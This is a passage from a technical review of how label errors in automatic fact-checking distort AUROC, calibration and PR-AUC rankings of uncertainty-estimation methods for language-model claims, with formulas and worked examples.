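Method X's scores depend only on how obscure the person is, so all claims in the same text get the same score. Method Y scores every correct claim above the wrong ones in the same text, but its scores are generally higher in the second text, perhaps because the wording there is plainer. The two texts together give 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong claim. Method X ranks nine pairs correctly and ties on six, for a pooled AUROC of 0.75, while Method Y ranks ten correctly, for 0.63. In the six pairs where both claims come from the same text, Method X always ties, for an AUROC of 0.50, and Method Y ranks every pair correctly, for 1.00.

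In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same text,

AUROC_pooled = w · AUROC_within + (1 − w) · AUROC_between.

In a real benchmark, w is small. With 100 biographies of similar length and accuracy, a wrong claim is in the same biography as about 1% of the correct claims, so w is about 0.01. A pooled AUROC then comes almost entirely from comparing claims about different people. This isn't a problem if accuracy varies little between people, because knowing who a claim is about then doesn't help predict whether it is correct. The 2024 benchmark may be close to that case, since everyone on its list is famous, but FActScore's list of 500 people is not.

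Methods respond to such differences between texts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bouchard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the simple sampling method's average confidence in a biography and the share of its claims that were correct. The correlation was 0.56 for the best method that asks questions. Some of the gap in pooled AUROC between the two families may therefore come from recognising obscure people rather than from finding the false claims in a biography, though we can't tell how much from the published scores.

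MUCH also pools across models, which have different error rates. In an average answer from Gemma 3 4B, about half of the claims are wrong, compared with about a fifth for Llama 3.1 8B. A method therefore scores better if it gives Gemma's text lower confidence throughout, and worse if Gemma assigns high probabilities to everything it writes. Neither effect has much to do with the method's ability to find the error in a particular answer.

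Pooled AUROC suits a company that wants to hold back the least reliable claims from thousands of answers, because it measures whether confidence scores are comparable between texts. Within-response AUROC suits someone reading a single biography and deciding which lines to check. However, a text without a wrong claim contributes no pairs to the within-response figure, so for a model that gets 95% of its claims right independently, about 36% of texts with 20 claims would drop out. Researchers must also decide whether to weight every pair or every text equally, because a long text with many errors contributes far more pairs than a short one. They can report both versions of AUROC without any extra labeling.

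### Grading a model that states its own confidence

Methods in these benchmarks all score the same claims from a given model, but training the model can change the claims it writes. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) introduces CURE, a training procedure that teaches Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence beside each one. VeriScore labels the claims in the training data, and a larger model then rewrites the stated confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Later stages train the model to prefer the corrected confidences to its original ones, and then to write more accurate claims.

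*Think Through Uncertainty* grades the result on FactBench, LongFact and FActScore's biographies. The AUROCs below also include LitCab, an earlier calibration method.

| Prompt set | Original model | LitCab | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.676 |

CURE ranks first by a clear margin on the first two sets and last on biographies. Its calibration error on biographies is also worse than the original model's, at 0.189 compared with 0.124. Testing on a single prompt set would have made CURE look either too good or too bad, which matters especially because most uncertainty research relies on biographies.

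The fall in AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that CURE is worse at judging its own claims. Training raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, so the two models wrote different claims. If CURE learned to leave out its most obvious errors, the ones that remain are harder to spot. Pooling may also matter, because part of the original model's 0.691 could come from low confidence in everything about obscure people.

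The Brier score on biographies rose from 0.239 to 0.268. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that stated a confidence of 0.5 for every claim would score 0.25. CURE's stated confidences rank the biography claims moderately well, but as probabilities they are less accurate than assigning 0.5 to every claim.

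## What random label errors do to the scores

Benchmarks rank uncertainty methods using labels that, in the audits, disagreed with people's judgements on 7% to 30% of claims. How much these errors distort the scores depends on which claims are mislabelled. The simplest case is independent label errors. The checker may be better at recognising true claims than false ones, but within each group its errors are independent of a method's confidence scores. For example, it might reject one true claim in ten at random. For errors like these, a short formula converts the true AUROC into the one a benchmark will measure.

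### Four kinds of pairs

AUROC compares pairs of claims, one labelled correct and one labelled wrong. Either label may be mistaken, so there are four kinds of pairs. In an appendix, Santilli and colleagues split the measured AUROC into these four kinds. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of claims labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of claims labelled wrong that really are wrong.

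| Claim labelled correct is really | Claim labelled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the pair is in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | ab | A |
| correct | correct | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| wrong | correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

In the second and third rows, both claims are of the same kind, so their order is a coin toss. In the last row both labels are mistaken, and the benchmark gives credit exactly when the method has the pair backwards. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

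measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

Label errors therefore multiply a method's lead over chance by a + b − 1. This factor equals the share of correct claims among those labelled correct minus the share among those labelled wrong. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) describes labels as highly noisy when this difference is small, because the two groups then contain nearly the same mixture of correct and wrong claims. The factor is 1 when labels are perfect and 0 when they are useless, in which case every method scores 0.5.

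Before these studies of language models' uncertainty, *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved an equivalent version of the formula for classifiers trained on mislabelled data. In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call the AUROC under independent errors "noisy but unbiased." This is misleading, because their appendix shows that the errors pull it towards 0.5.

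### Half the claims wrong, or a tenth

The formula is simplest when half of the claims are wrong and the checker mislabels a share p of each kind. Then a and b both equal 1 − p, and

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p.

Amit and colleagues found that e random label errors among N claims lower an AUROC of A by about (e/N)(2A − 1) on balanced data. The best methods therefore lose the most. At 10% noise, a perfect method scores 0.90, while a method at chance stays at 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a result that agrees with this, also assuming balanced classes. To avoid such errors, Amit and colleagues built their benchmark, SALT, from tasks with exact answer keys.

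Biographies by good models rarely contain equal numbers of correct and wrong claims. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the checker labels 90% of each kind correctly. It accepts 810 of the 900 correct claims and 10 of the 100 wrong ones, so a is 810/820, or 0.988. It rejects 90 wrong claims but also 90 correct ones, so b is only 0.5. The factor a + b − 1 is then 0.488, and a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.65. The formula for balanced data would have predicted 0.74, which is the score a perfect method would get with these labels.

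This is easy to get wrong because Santilli and colleagues call a and b the "TPR" and "TNR." Those abbreviations usually mean the share of correct claims that the checker accepts and the share of wrong claims that it rejects, which are both 0.9 in this example. Using 0.9 for both a and b in the formula gives 0.74 again.

The next table keeps the same 90% checker and varies only how often the writing model is wrong.

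| Claims that are wrong | a | b | Factor | True 0.80 measures | True 1.00 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.955 | 0.794 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.994 | 0.321 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

A checker that was good enough for 2023 models may therefore be too weak for newer ones, even if its error rate stays the same.

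Nearly all of the drop in AUROC in the 10% case comes from true claims that the checker rejects. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.66 if the checker's only errors were rejecting a tenth of the true claims, and 0.797 if its only errors were accepting a tenth of the false ones.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same asymmetry in simulations of medical imaging. They gave 10% of 10,000 patients a disease and had a simulated language model label the patients, with a false alarm for a tenth of the healthy ones. A perfect diagnostic model then appeared to find only about 53% of the cases, because the other 47% of "cases" were healthy people. (The abstract attributes the 53% to false alarms for only 5% of healthy patients, but that rate would give 69%.)

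People can estimate a and b directly by checking a sample of accepted claims and a sample of rejected ones. In the VeriScore audit by Amatya and colleagues, people confirmed 97% of the acceptances and 65% of the rejections on claims where the two annotators agreed, which makes the factor 0.62. If the errors were independent, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would be expected to score 0.69, and a perfect method would be expected to score 0.81.

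### When the errors fall in the worst places

Random errors partly cancel, but a few badly placed ones can do more harm. Amit and colleagues give a worst-case shift of 2e/N for e errors among N claims, again for balanced data. One flipped label can affect only the pairs that contain that claim, which are 2/N of all pairs, and Amit and colleagues multiply this share by e.

This bound is first-order because it treats the flips as if they didn't affect one another. With 100 claims and ten errors, a perfect method's score could fall under the bound from 1.00 to 0.80. If the errors hit the five most confident correct claims and the five least confident wrong ones, the score actually falls to (45/50)², or 0.81. The gap between the bound and the actual score grows with the number of errors.

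The assumption that correct and wrong claims are balanced matters more. If only 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, each wrong claim appears in 1% of the pairs of correct and wrong claims that AUROC compares. One bad label can then move the AUROC by 0.01, which is five times the 2/N estimate and as large as the gap between many published methods.

### The order survives, in expectation

If two methods are evaluated on the same claims and labels, a and b are the same for both, so the method with the higher true AUROC also has the higher expected measured AUROC as long as a + b is greater than 1. Santilli and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Independent errors can hide a difference between methods, but they don't systematically favour either one.

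This protection doesn't extend to comparisons between models. Suppose a method has a true AUROC of 0.75 on a model whose claims are wrong 30% of the time and 0.80 on one whose claims are wrong 5% of the time. With the 90% checker, its measured AUROC is 0.69 on the first and 0.59 on the second, so the method seems to work worse on the more accurate model when it actually works better. This may partly explain why claim-conditioned probability did so poorly on GPT-3.5-turbo, which had the fewest claims labelled wrong of the four models in the Fadeeva study.

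Within-response AUROC has a similar weakness, because labels can be more accurate for some texts than for others. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) studies the equivalent problem for search engines, which rank documents separately for each query. Moderate label noise does not change which of two ranking methods scores higher, but this is not guaranteed if the noise varies arbitrarily from query to query.

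Take two biographies, one of a famous person with a factor of 0.8 and one of an obscure person with a factor of 0.3:

| | Famous person | Obscure person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, true AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Second method, true AUROC | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| First method, measured | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Second method, measured | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The second method is better on average but appears worse when measured, because it is strongest on the text with the less accurate labels. This happens even though the label errors within each text are independent of both methods' scores.

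### How many claims a comparison needs

Random label errors also preserve the order of methods only on average over many possible sets of errors, and a benchmark normally contains just one set. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that any one set will favor some methods over others by chance. On short question-answering tasks, they varied the judging model, its prompt and its random sampling. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Some of this variation would cancel when two methods share the same labels, and some of it reflects consistent differences between judges rather than chance.

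Random label errors shrink the gap between two methods' scores, which makes the gap harder to tell from chance. In the 10% example, a true gap of 0.05 becomes an expected gap of 0.024. The standard error of an AUROC hardly changes, staying a little over 0.02 for 1,000 independent claims if the scores of correct and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width. If the two methods' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, as before, a researcher would need about 850 claims with true labels, or about 3,800 with noisy ones, for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

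Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of claims, so halving the gap generally requires about four times as many claims. In a related result for training classifiers, *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) bounds the error in the true AUROC by the sampling error on noisy labels divided by the same factor, a + b − 1.

For a true gap of 0.01, the two figures rise to about 21,000 and 94,000 claims. The four English sets in the Fadeeva study contain 12,723 claims in total. A lead of 0.01 on one of these sets is therefore weak evidence, even if random noise is the only problem with the labels.

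### Resampling whole texts

Those figures are too optimistic because they are based on treating claims as independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims in one biography wrong. Amit and colleagues found that early mistakes in an answer make later ones more likely. Label errors can also cluster without depending on the confidence scores, for instance when a search fails to find the only page that covers a person's career.

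A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If each text has m claims and the correlation between claims from the same text is r, the sample is worth as much as one with

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent claims. With 100 biographies of 25 claims and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,500 claims are worth about 735. The formula is exact for averages and only a guide for AUROC, and a comparison of two methods on the same texts usually loses less.

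Resampling whole texts is a safer way to measure the uncertainty. From 100 biographies, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, keeps every claim in them with its label and both methods' scores, and computes the difference between the two AUROCs. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Resampling individual claims would usually make the interval too narrow, because it breaks up groups of related errors. If a benchmark has several answers to each question, as MUCH does, the program should draw questions and keep all of their answers together.

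Resampling shows how much a result depends on the choice of texts, but it can't undo the shrinkage. In the 10% example, the interval for a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would be centered near 0.65, and adding texts would narrow it without moving it toward 0.80.

### Calibration error

Menon and colleagues found evidence that AUROC and balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, are essentially the only measures whose best method stays the same under any independent noise of this kind. Calibration error compares confidence with the share of claims labelled correct, and label errors move that share directly. If a checker labels 90% of each kind correctly and a share m of the claims in a bin is truly correct, the share labelled correct is

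0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.8m.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives the general form of this effect. For example, if 10% of labels are flipped at random, a bin that is 90% correct appears 82% correct, and one that is 10% correct appears 18% correct. A perfectly calibrated method therefore looks overconfident at confidences above 0.5 and underconfident below it.

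Unlike with AUROC, random label errors can reverse the ranking of two methods by calibration error, even when both are scored on the same claims. Suppose half of the claims are all correct and the other half are 80% correct. One method gives the two halves confidences of 1.00 and 0.80, so its true calibration error is zero. Another gives them 0.90 and 0.74, so its true calibration error is 0.08. If the noisy labels mark 90% and 74% of the claims as correct, the first method's measured error is 0.08 and the second's is zero.

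Tuning the first method on these labels would give it the second method's confidences. Hanada and Futami also found that adjusting a model to noisy labels can worsen its true calibration. They add that a larger test set does not remove the bias, and that averaging several annotators' labels or taking a majority vote may not remove it either. The bias depends on the net noise in each bin rather than on which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this point for a simpler kind of noise.

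*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a reversal in a comparison of the judging system JEV with GPT-6 on 240 answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Under the original labels, JEV had the lower calibration error and Brier score. After people corrected 28 of the labels, GPT-6 did better on both measures, although neither system's probabilities had changed. The corrections did not come from a random audit, and the original errors may not have been independent of the two systems' scores. Still, the case shows that correcting 12% of the labels can change which system scores better.

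### PR-AUC

When wrong claims are the target, independent label errors change even the chance level of PR-AUC. In the 10% example, the checker labels 180 of 1,000 claims wrong, so the PR-AUC of a method with random scores rises from 0.10 to 0.18. A perfect method falls from 1.00 to about 0.60. It ranks the 100 wrong claims first, but the checker labels only 90 of them wrong. The other 90 claims labeled wrong are true claims scattered at random through the rest of the ranking.

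PR-AUCs aren't comparable between sets with different shares of wrong claims. Two checkers with different error rates create this problem even on the same claims, because they mark different shares of them as wrong.

Random label errors can also reverse the order of methods by PR-AUC. Suppose one method gives its lowest scores to 24% of the wrong claims and ranks everything else at random. Another places all the wrong claims in its lowest-scored 30%, mixed at random with correct ones. On a large set of claims with true labels, the first method has the higher PR-AUC, 0.36 to 0.33. With labels from the 90% checker, it has the lower PR-AUC, 0.31 to 0.32. Much of the first method's advantage came from perfect precision at the start of its list, and the noisy labels cap that precision at 0.9.

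### Testing the formula on real labels

In the Fadeeva study, annotators checked 100 Vicuna claims by hand, which allows a rough test of the independence assumption. FActScore accepted about 85% of the claims that the annotators supported and rejected about 59% of the others. About 30 of the claims were unsupported, so a is about 0.83 and b about 0.63, which gives a factor of 0.46.

Claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.78 under the human labels, so independent errors should have reduced it to about 0.63 under FActScore's labels. It was actually 0.74, slightly above the 0.73 expected of a perfect method if errors were independent. The other four methods' AUROCs were also well above their predicted values. With so few claims, chance could explain part of this, and the methods' results are not independent. But we would expect this pattern if FActScore tended to accept the same false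 claims that the methods scored highly.

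## How shared errors change which method ranks first

On the hand-checked Vicuna claims, FActScore and the uncertainty methods may have made some of the same mistakes. Unlike random label errors, shared errors can favour one method over another, and a larger benchmark doesn't remove that advantage.

Santilli and colleagues trace such errors to the text. A checker normally has no access to the confidence scores, and most methods have no access to the labels, so their errors can be correlated only if both respond to something in the prompt or the answer. In one of their examples, a rare word lowers the probability the model assigns to an answer and also makes the answer look less like the reference answer. If a checker rejects a correct answer for that reason, the evaluation rewards the method for giving that answer low confidence.

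### Eight claims and one wrong label

Take eight claims, of which c1 to c4 are correct and w1 to w4 are wrong. Two methods rank them from most to least confident:

- Method A: c1 c2 c3 w1 c4 w2 w3 w4
- Method B: c1 c2 w4 c3 c4 w1 w2 w3

The claims form 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong claim. Method A ranks only one pair in the wrong order, w1 above c4, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Method B ranks w4 above both c3 and c4, so its AUROC is 14/16, or 0.88.

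If the checker accepts w4 by mistake, five claims count as correct and three as wrong, which makes 15 pairs. Method B has all of them in order and scores 1.00. Method A correctly ranks w4 last, but the mistaken label makes this count as an error in all three pairs that contain w4. Method A also misorders w1 and c4, so its score falls to 11/15, or 0.73, and it loses its lead to Method B.

The order depends on which wrong claim the checker accepts:

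| Wrong claim accepted | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| w2 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| w3 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| w4 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the checker picked one of the four at random, Method A would rank first in three of the four cases and on average. But w4 might be a falsehood that many websites repeat. Method B could then give it high confidence because it appeared often in the writing model's training data, and the checker could accept it because it appears in search results.

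The formula for independent errors needs one more term to cover such cases:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1) + s

As before, a is the share of accepted claims that are correct, and b is the share of rejected claims that are wrong. The term s is the shift that shared errors add for a given method. With w4 accepted, s is −0.12 for Method A and +0.20 for Method B.

In their appendix, Santilli and colleagues argue that a method gains when the checker tends to accept the claims the method is confident about, and loses in the opposite case. They conclude that a method that gains will have a higher measured AUROC than its true one. That doesn't follow, because independent errors lower the measured AUROC, and the gain is relative to that lower value. On the Vicuna claims, for example, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) scored higher than independent errors alone would predict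 but still lower than under human labels.

Shrinking the gap between two methods also makes their order easier to reverse. The worse method ranks first when its shift exceeds the better method's by more than their true gap multiplied by a + b − 1. If 10% of claims are wrong and the checker correctly labels 90% of the wrong claims and 90% of the right ones, that factor is 0.49. A true lead of 0.05 then disappears if the other method's shift is 0.025 larger.

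Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a different formula, which separates correctly labelled claims from mislabelled ones and assumes that a pair with one claim from each group is in order half the time. In the eight-claim example, the formula would give Method A 0.83 and Method B 0.90. It predicts the reversal but greatly understates its size, because Method B ranks w4 above every claim labelled wrong and Method A ranks it below all of them.

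### Answer length as a common cause

Santilli and colleagues looked for shared errors in short question answering. Four small models gave one-sentence answers to questions from four datasets, and eight uncertainty methods scored the answers. The team then changed only the correctness function, the procedure that decides whether an answer is right. They tried seven functions, some with several thresholds, and the ranking of the methods changed with the function.

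The main cause they identified is answer length. ROUGE-1, a common correctness function, measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, and extra words lower the score. A full sentence can therefore be marked wrong even though it contains the right name. Sequence probability, a common uncertainty method, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which are each below 1, so a longer answer gets a lower confidence.

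The table shows some of the rank correlations that Santilli and colleagues report, with scores oriented so that higher means more confident. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is a large language model that compares each answer with the reference.

| Confidence score | With answer length | With ROUGE-1 | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
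| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on a judge's labels | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Sequence probability looks far better than perplexity under ROUGE-1 and slightly worse under the judge. Most of its apparent advantage under ROUGE-1 comes from length, since brevity alone has a correlation of 0.7 with ROUGE-1 and none with the judge. Santilli and colleagues included two baselines that score an answer only by its length. These did about as well as real methods under correctness functions that compare words or embeddings, but came last under the judges.

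To find out which labels to trust, the team had four people label each of 450 answers. The judge's agreement with each person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.80 and 0.85, about the same as the agreement between people. Kappa was only 0.45 to 0.47 for ROUGE-1, and zero for ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which several published evaluations use. The team told the annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so the result shows that a judge can match an answer to a reference, which is easier than checking a claim without one.

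Other correctness functions make errors on short answers instead. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the usual implementation of BLEU gives a score of zero whenever the answer or its reference has fewer than four words, even if the answer is right. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared six uncertainty methods on questions that Mistral 7B answered, and their order changed when a GPT-4o mini judge replaced ROUGE-L as the measure of correctness. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, rose from fourth to first. Perplexity fell from third to fifth, and its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this AUROC drop as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score, but the drop is 31% relative to the original score.

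### How far the labels can move a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how good each method could look if a researcher chose the correctness function to suit it. For each of 14 methods, they searched for the function and settings that helped it most, then measured how often it finished in the top three. They compared this with how often it did so when they averaged over several model judges.

| Method | Average over judges | Most favourable function |
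|---|---|---|
| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |

Minimum token log-probability, which scores an answer by its least likely token, rose from an eighth of the comparisons to half. Under the labels that suited it best, answer length finished in the top three as often as the best method did under the judges.

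The increases overstate the effect of shared errors, because picking the best of many noisy results would raise every method's share somewhat even if all the label errors were independent. The experiment is better evidence of how much a researcher can influence the result, deliberately or by luck, when nobody has fixed the labels in advance.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared how seven uncertainty methods rank under human correctness labels and under labels from automatic judges. The methods scored four models' answers to 300 short questions, and the judges were grouped as good, medium or bad by their F1 score against the human labels. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and question set, the method that ranked first under human labels had a rank of 1.7 with good judges, 3.1 with medium ones and 4.4 with bad ones. Ordering the seven methods at random would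 give it an average rank of 4.

Part of this decline would occur without shared errors. Each combination has only about 100 answers, so which method ranks first under human labels depends partly on chance, and random label errors add noise. But random errors don't, on average, raise an AUROC that is already above 0.5, and several AUROCs rose sharply. On trivia answers by Qwen2.5-7B, predictive entropy was the worst of the seven methods under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the bad judges, its AUROC averaged 0.96 and it usually ranked first. Semantic confidence, the best method under human labels, fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and usually ranked last or next to last.

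Good judges distorted the ranking of methods far less, but even those with F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking. F1 summarises how many mistakes of each kind a judge makes, but does not measure which method was confident in the mislabelled answers.

Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, and 61 of them used automatic labels. Only 14 of the 61 compared those labels with human ones, and fewer still tested whether the labels changed how the methods ranked.

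### From short answers to claims

The length bias of ROUGE should matter little for claims, because most claims are short and a claim checker looks for evidence instead of counting the words shared with a reference answer. A weaker bias against long claims may remain. If a checker finds the evidence for each true detail 95% of the time, it will wrongly reject 5% of true claims with one detail and 19% of those with four. Maximum probability, like sequence probability, gives long claims less confidence, so it would be rewarded for its low confidence in some of these wrongly rejected claims. Perplexity would benefit less because it averages over tokens.

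One test by Ielanskyi and colleagues comes closer to long-form text. In the COLLIE dataset, a model has to write text that meets stated constraints, and a program checks whether it does. As with biographies, many different texts can be right. The model judges compared each text with a reference text, and their labels mostly failed to reproduce the ranking of methods obtained from the program's exact labels. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking that correlated with the exact one. A judge that does well on trivia may therefore rank methods badly on a task with many right answers.

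The argument from short answers also applies to long-form text, although the specific numbers do not. The argument requires only that the checker's mistakes and a method's scores have a common cause, and several features of long-form claims could be one.

### Fame, vagueness and position

Fame is probably the most important source of shared errors. Sources cover obscure people less fully, so a checker wrongly rejects more true claims about them. Models are also more uncertain about obscure people, so many methods give those claims low confidence.

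Suppose a model writes 500 claims about famous people and 500 about obscure people, and 80% are true in each group. The checker rejects every false claim, but it accepts 95% of the true claims about famous people and only 60% of those about obscure people. A method that scores each claim only by the person's fame has an AUROC of 0.50 against the correct labels, which is no better than chance, but 0.65 against the checker's labels. A method that ignores fame and has an AUROC of 0.70 against the correct labels gets only 0.61 against the checker's labels.

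Real models make more mistakes about obscure people, so a method deserves some credit for recognising who is obscure. Incomplete sources make that credit too large. This may have helped the sampling methods in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, where the methods' average confidence in a biography closely followed the share of its claims that the grader accepted. Computing AUROC within each response would remove most of the effect, because nearly all the claims in a biography are about the same person.

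The same mistake occurs with short answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers and found that many automatic labels erred mainly by classing correct answers as hallucinated because the answers added true details missing from the reference. The researchers point out that splitting an answer into claims doesn't solve this, since somebody must still decide how to label a true claim that the reference omits.

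Vague claims can affect checkers, methods and people alike. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, separates errors due to the annotator from errors due to the item being labelled. An ambiguous claim can lead two careful annotators to the same mistake, so adding annotators doesn't necessarily correct it.

Methods based on token probabilities or sampling will tend to give high confidence to the claim that a scientist "made significant contributions to her field," because the words are predictable and most fresh answers about a scientist contain something similar. A method that turns the claim into a question, such as what she contributed, will get varied replies and give it low confidence. If the claim is false but a lenient checker accepts it because of a loosely related passage, the error raises the benchmark scores of the probability-based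 and sampling-based methods. If the claim is true but a strict checker rejects it because no passage states it directly, the error lowers their scores and raises the question-based method's score. Annotators lowered CCP's score in this way when they rejected the claim that Sagan was a prolific writer, which CCP had given a confidence of 0.999.

A claim's position in the text could also matter. Resampled answers will usually repeat the well-known facts that open a biography but may include different minor events later on, so a sampling method can give a true late claim low confidence because the other answers don't mention it. If the checker also fails to find that claim in its source and marks it false, the method's low confidence counts as correct.

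Methods based on token probabilities may gain less from this, because earlier names and topics can make later words easier to predict. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on label errors. Within-response AUROC wouldn't remove these effects, since it still compares early claims with late ones. Comparing only claims from similar positions would be a better test.

### When the checker and the method have parts in common

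The risk is clearest when one language model supplies both the labels and the confidence scores. Santilli and colleagues warn that the judge's errors would then probably correlate with the method's scores and inflate the method's AUROC, though they expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors. Related models can cause the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, notes that models from one family often have similar training data and gaps in knowledge. A GPT-based judge may then approve an error in GPT-written clinical text that neither model can recognise.

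Ilia and Aziz used Llama 3.1 8B both to write answers and to judge them. The wrong answers it accepted tended to be ones it had written with a high average token probability, which would favour the method based on that probability. They saw this pattern in a plot of about 100 answers, so the example illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

The uncertainty method and the fact-checker can also overlap in a smaller component. Many sampling methods use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to decide whether a fresh answer agrees with a claim. Some fact-checkers use a similar model to compare the claim with evidence. Godbole and Jia found that such checkers rely heavily on shared wording.

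For example, a response might falsely claim that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1912, while the fresh answers all give the correct year, 1911. An entailment model that misses the difference between the years will count those answers as agreeing with the claim, so the sampling method gives the claim high confidence. The checker may then make the same mistake when it compares the claim with an encyclopedia sentence that says 1911, and label the claim correct. The benchmark would record a success for the sampling method, although both steps failed. A method that used the probability of the token "1912" could give the claim low confidence and lose points for it.

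Checkers that label claims from memory create a similar problem. Because FaStfact searches only when the checking model has low confidence, its remaining errors are concentrated among false claims that the model confidently labels as true. A writing model with similar training data is likely to rate many of the same claims as true. The labels would then inflate the scores of methods that ask the writing model whether a claim is true, and penalize any method that detected the falsehoods.

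Trained probes learn from labels directly, so if the same checker labels the training and test claims, a probe can learn the checker's biases along with the difference between true and false. In the table from Santilli and colleagues, the probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, while the one trained on a judge's labels had none. Each probe also agreed better with the kind of label it was trained on.

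*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes the same problem in a collection of 400,000 document images. Many of the labels are wrong in a consistent direction, and a model trained on them became confident in the wrong labels. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal the problem because their labels contain the same errors. Similarly, a probe trained on one checker's labels could learn, for example, that late claims about obscure people are usually labeled wrong, and a test using the same checker's labels would appear to confirm this.

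### Few direct tests on long texts

Researchers could test directly for shared errors by having people label a sample of claims from long texts, then comparing how the methods rank under human and automatic labels for the same claims. Fadeeva and colleagues seem to have published the only such comparison, in which CCP ranked first under both sets of labels for 100 claims.

That result is reassuring about CCP's first place, but the scores also show signs of shared errors. The measured AUROC exceeds the one expected from independent errors by about 0.11 for CCP and about 0.07 for each of the other four methods. FActScore's labels therefore seem to have helped every method, and CCP perhaps most. With only about 30 rejected claims, the 0.04 difference between those figures could easily be chance. The test also covered famous people, included no sampling methods and used a checker from 2023.

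Other researchers have checked the labels, but not whether errors in them change how the methods rank. Dentan and colleagues compared the automatic labels in *MUCH* with human ones, but its answers are short. For *LoVeC*, two annotators fact-checked sentences from long texts, using the same instructions as the GPT-4o checker. These audits measure how often a checker is wrong, but two checkers with the same error rate can still produce different rankings.

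The closest result for long texts comes from Amatya and colleagues, who found that the ranking of methods for training factual models changed when they checked claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results. This doesn't show whether different evidence would change the ranking of confidence scores, because each training method produced its own claims, whereas most uncertainty methods score the same claims.

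Ilia and Aziz leave long texts to future work. Until someone repeats their comparison on a few thousand claims from biographies and other long answers, nobody can say how often shared errors change which claim-level method ranks first. Large gaps, such as sampling methods' lead of more than 0.1 over question-based ones, are less likely to reverse than leads of 0.01 or 0.02. But the fame example shows that incomplete sources alone can make a useless method look better than one with a true AUROC of 0.70, so shared errors can reverse large gaps too.

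## Ways to obtain better labels

Researchers can measure a checker's errors and correct for them, combine several judges to reduce errors, or choose tasks whose answers they already know. Each approach removes some errors but has drawbacks.

### Correcting a score from an audit

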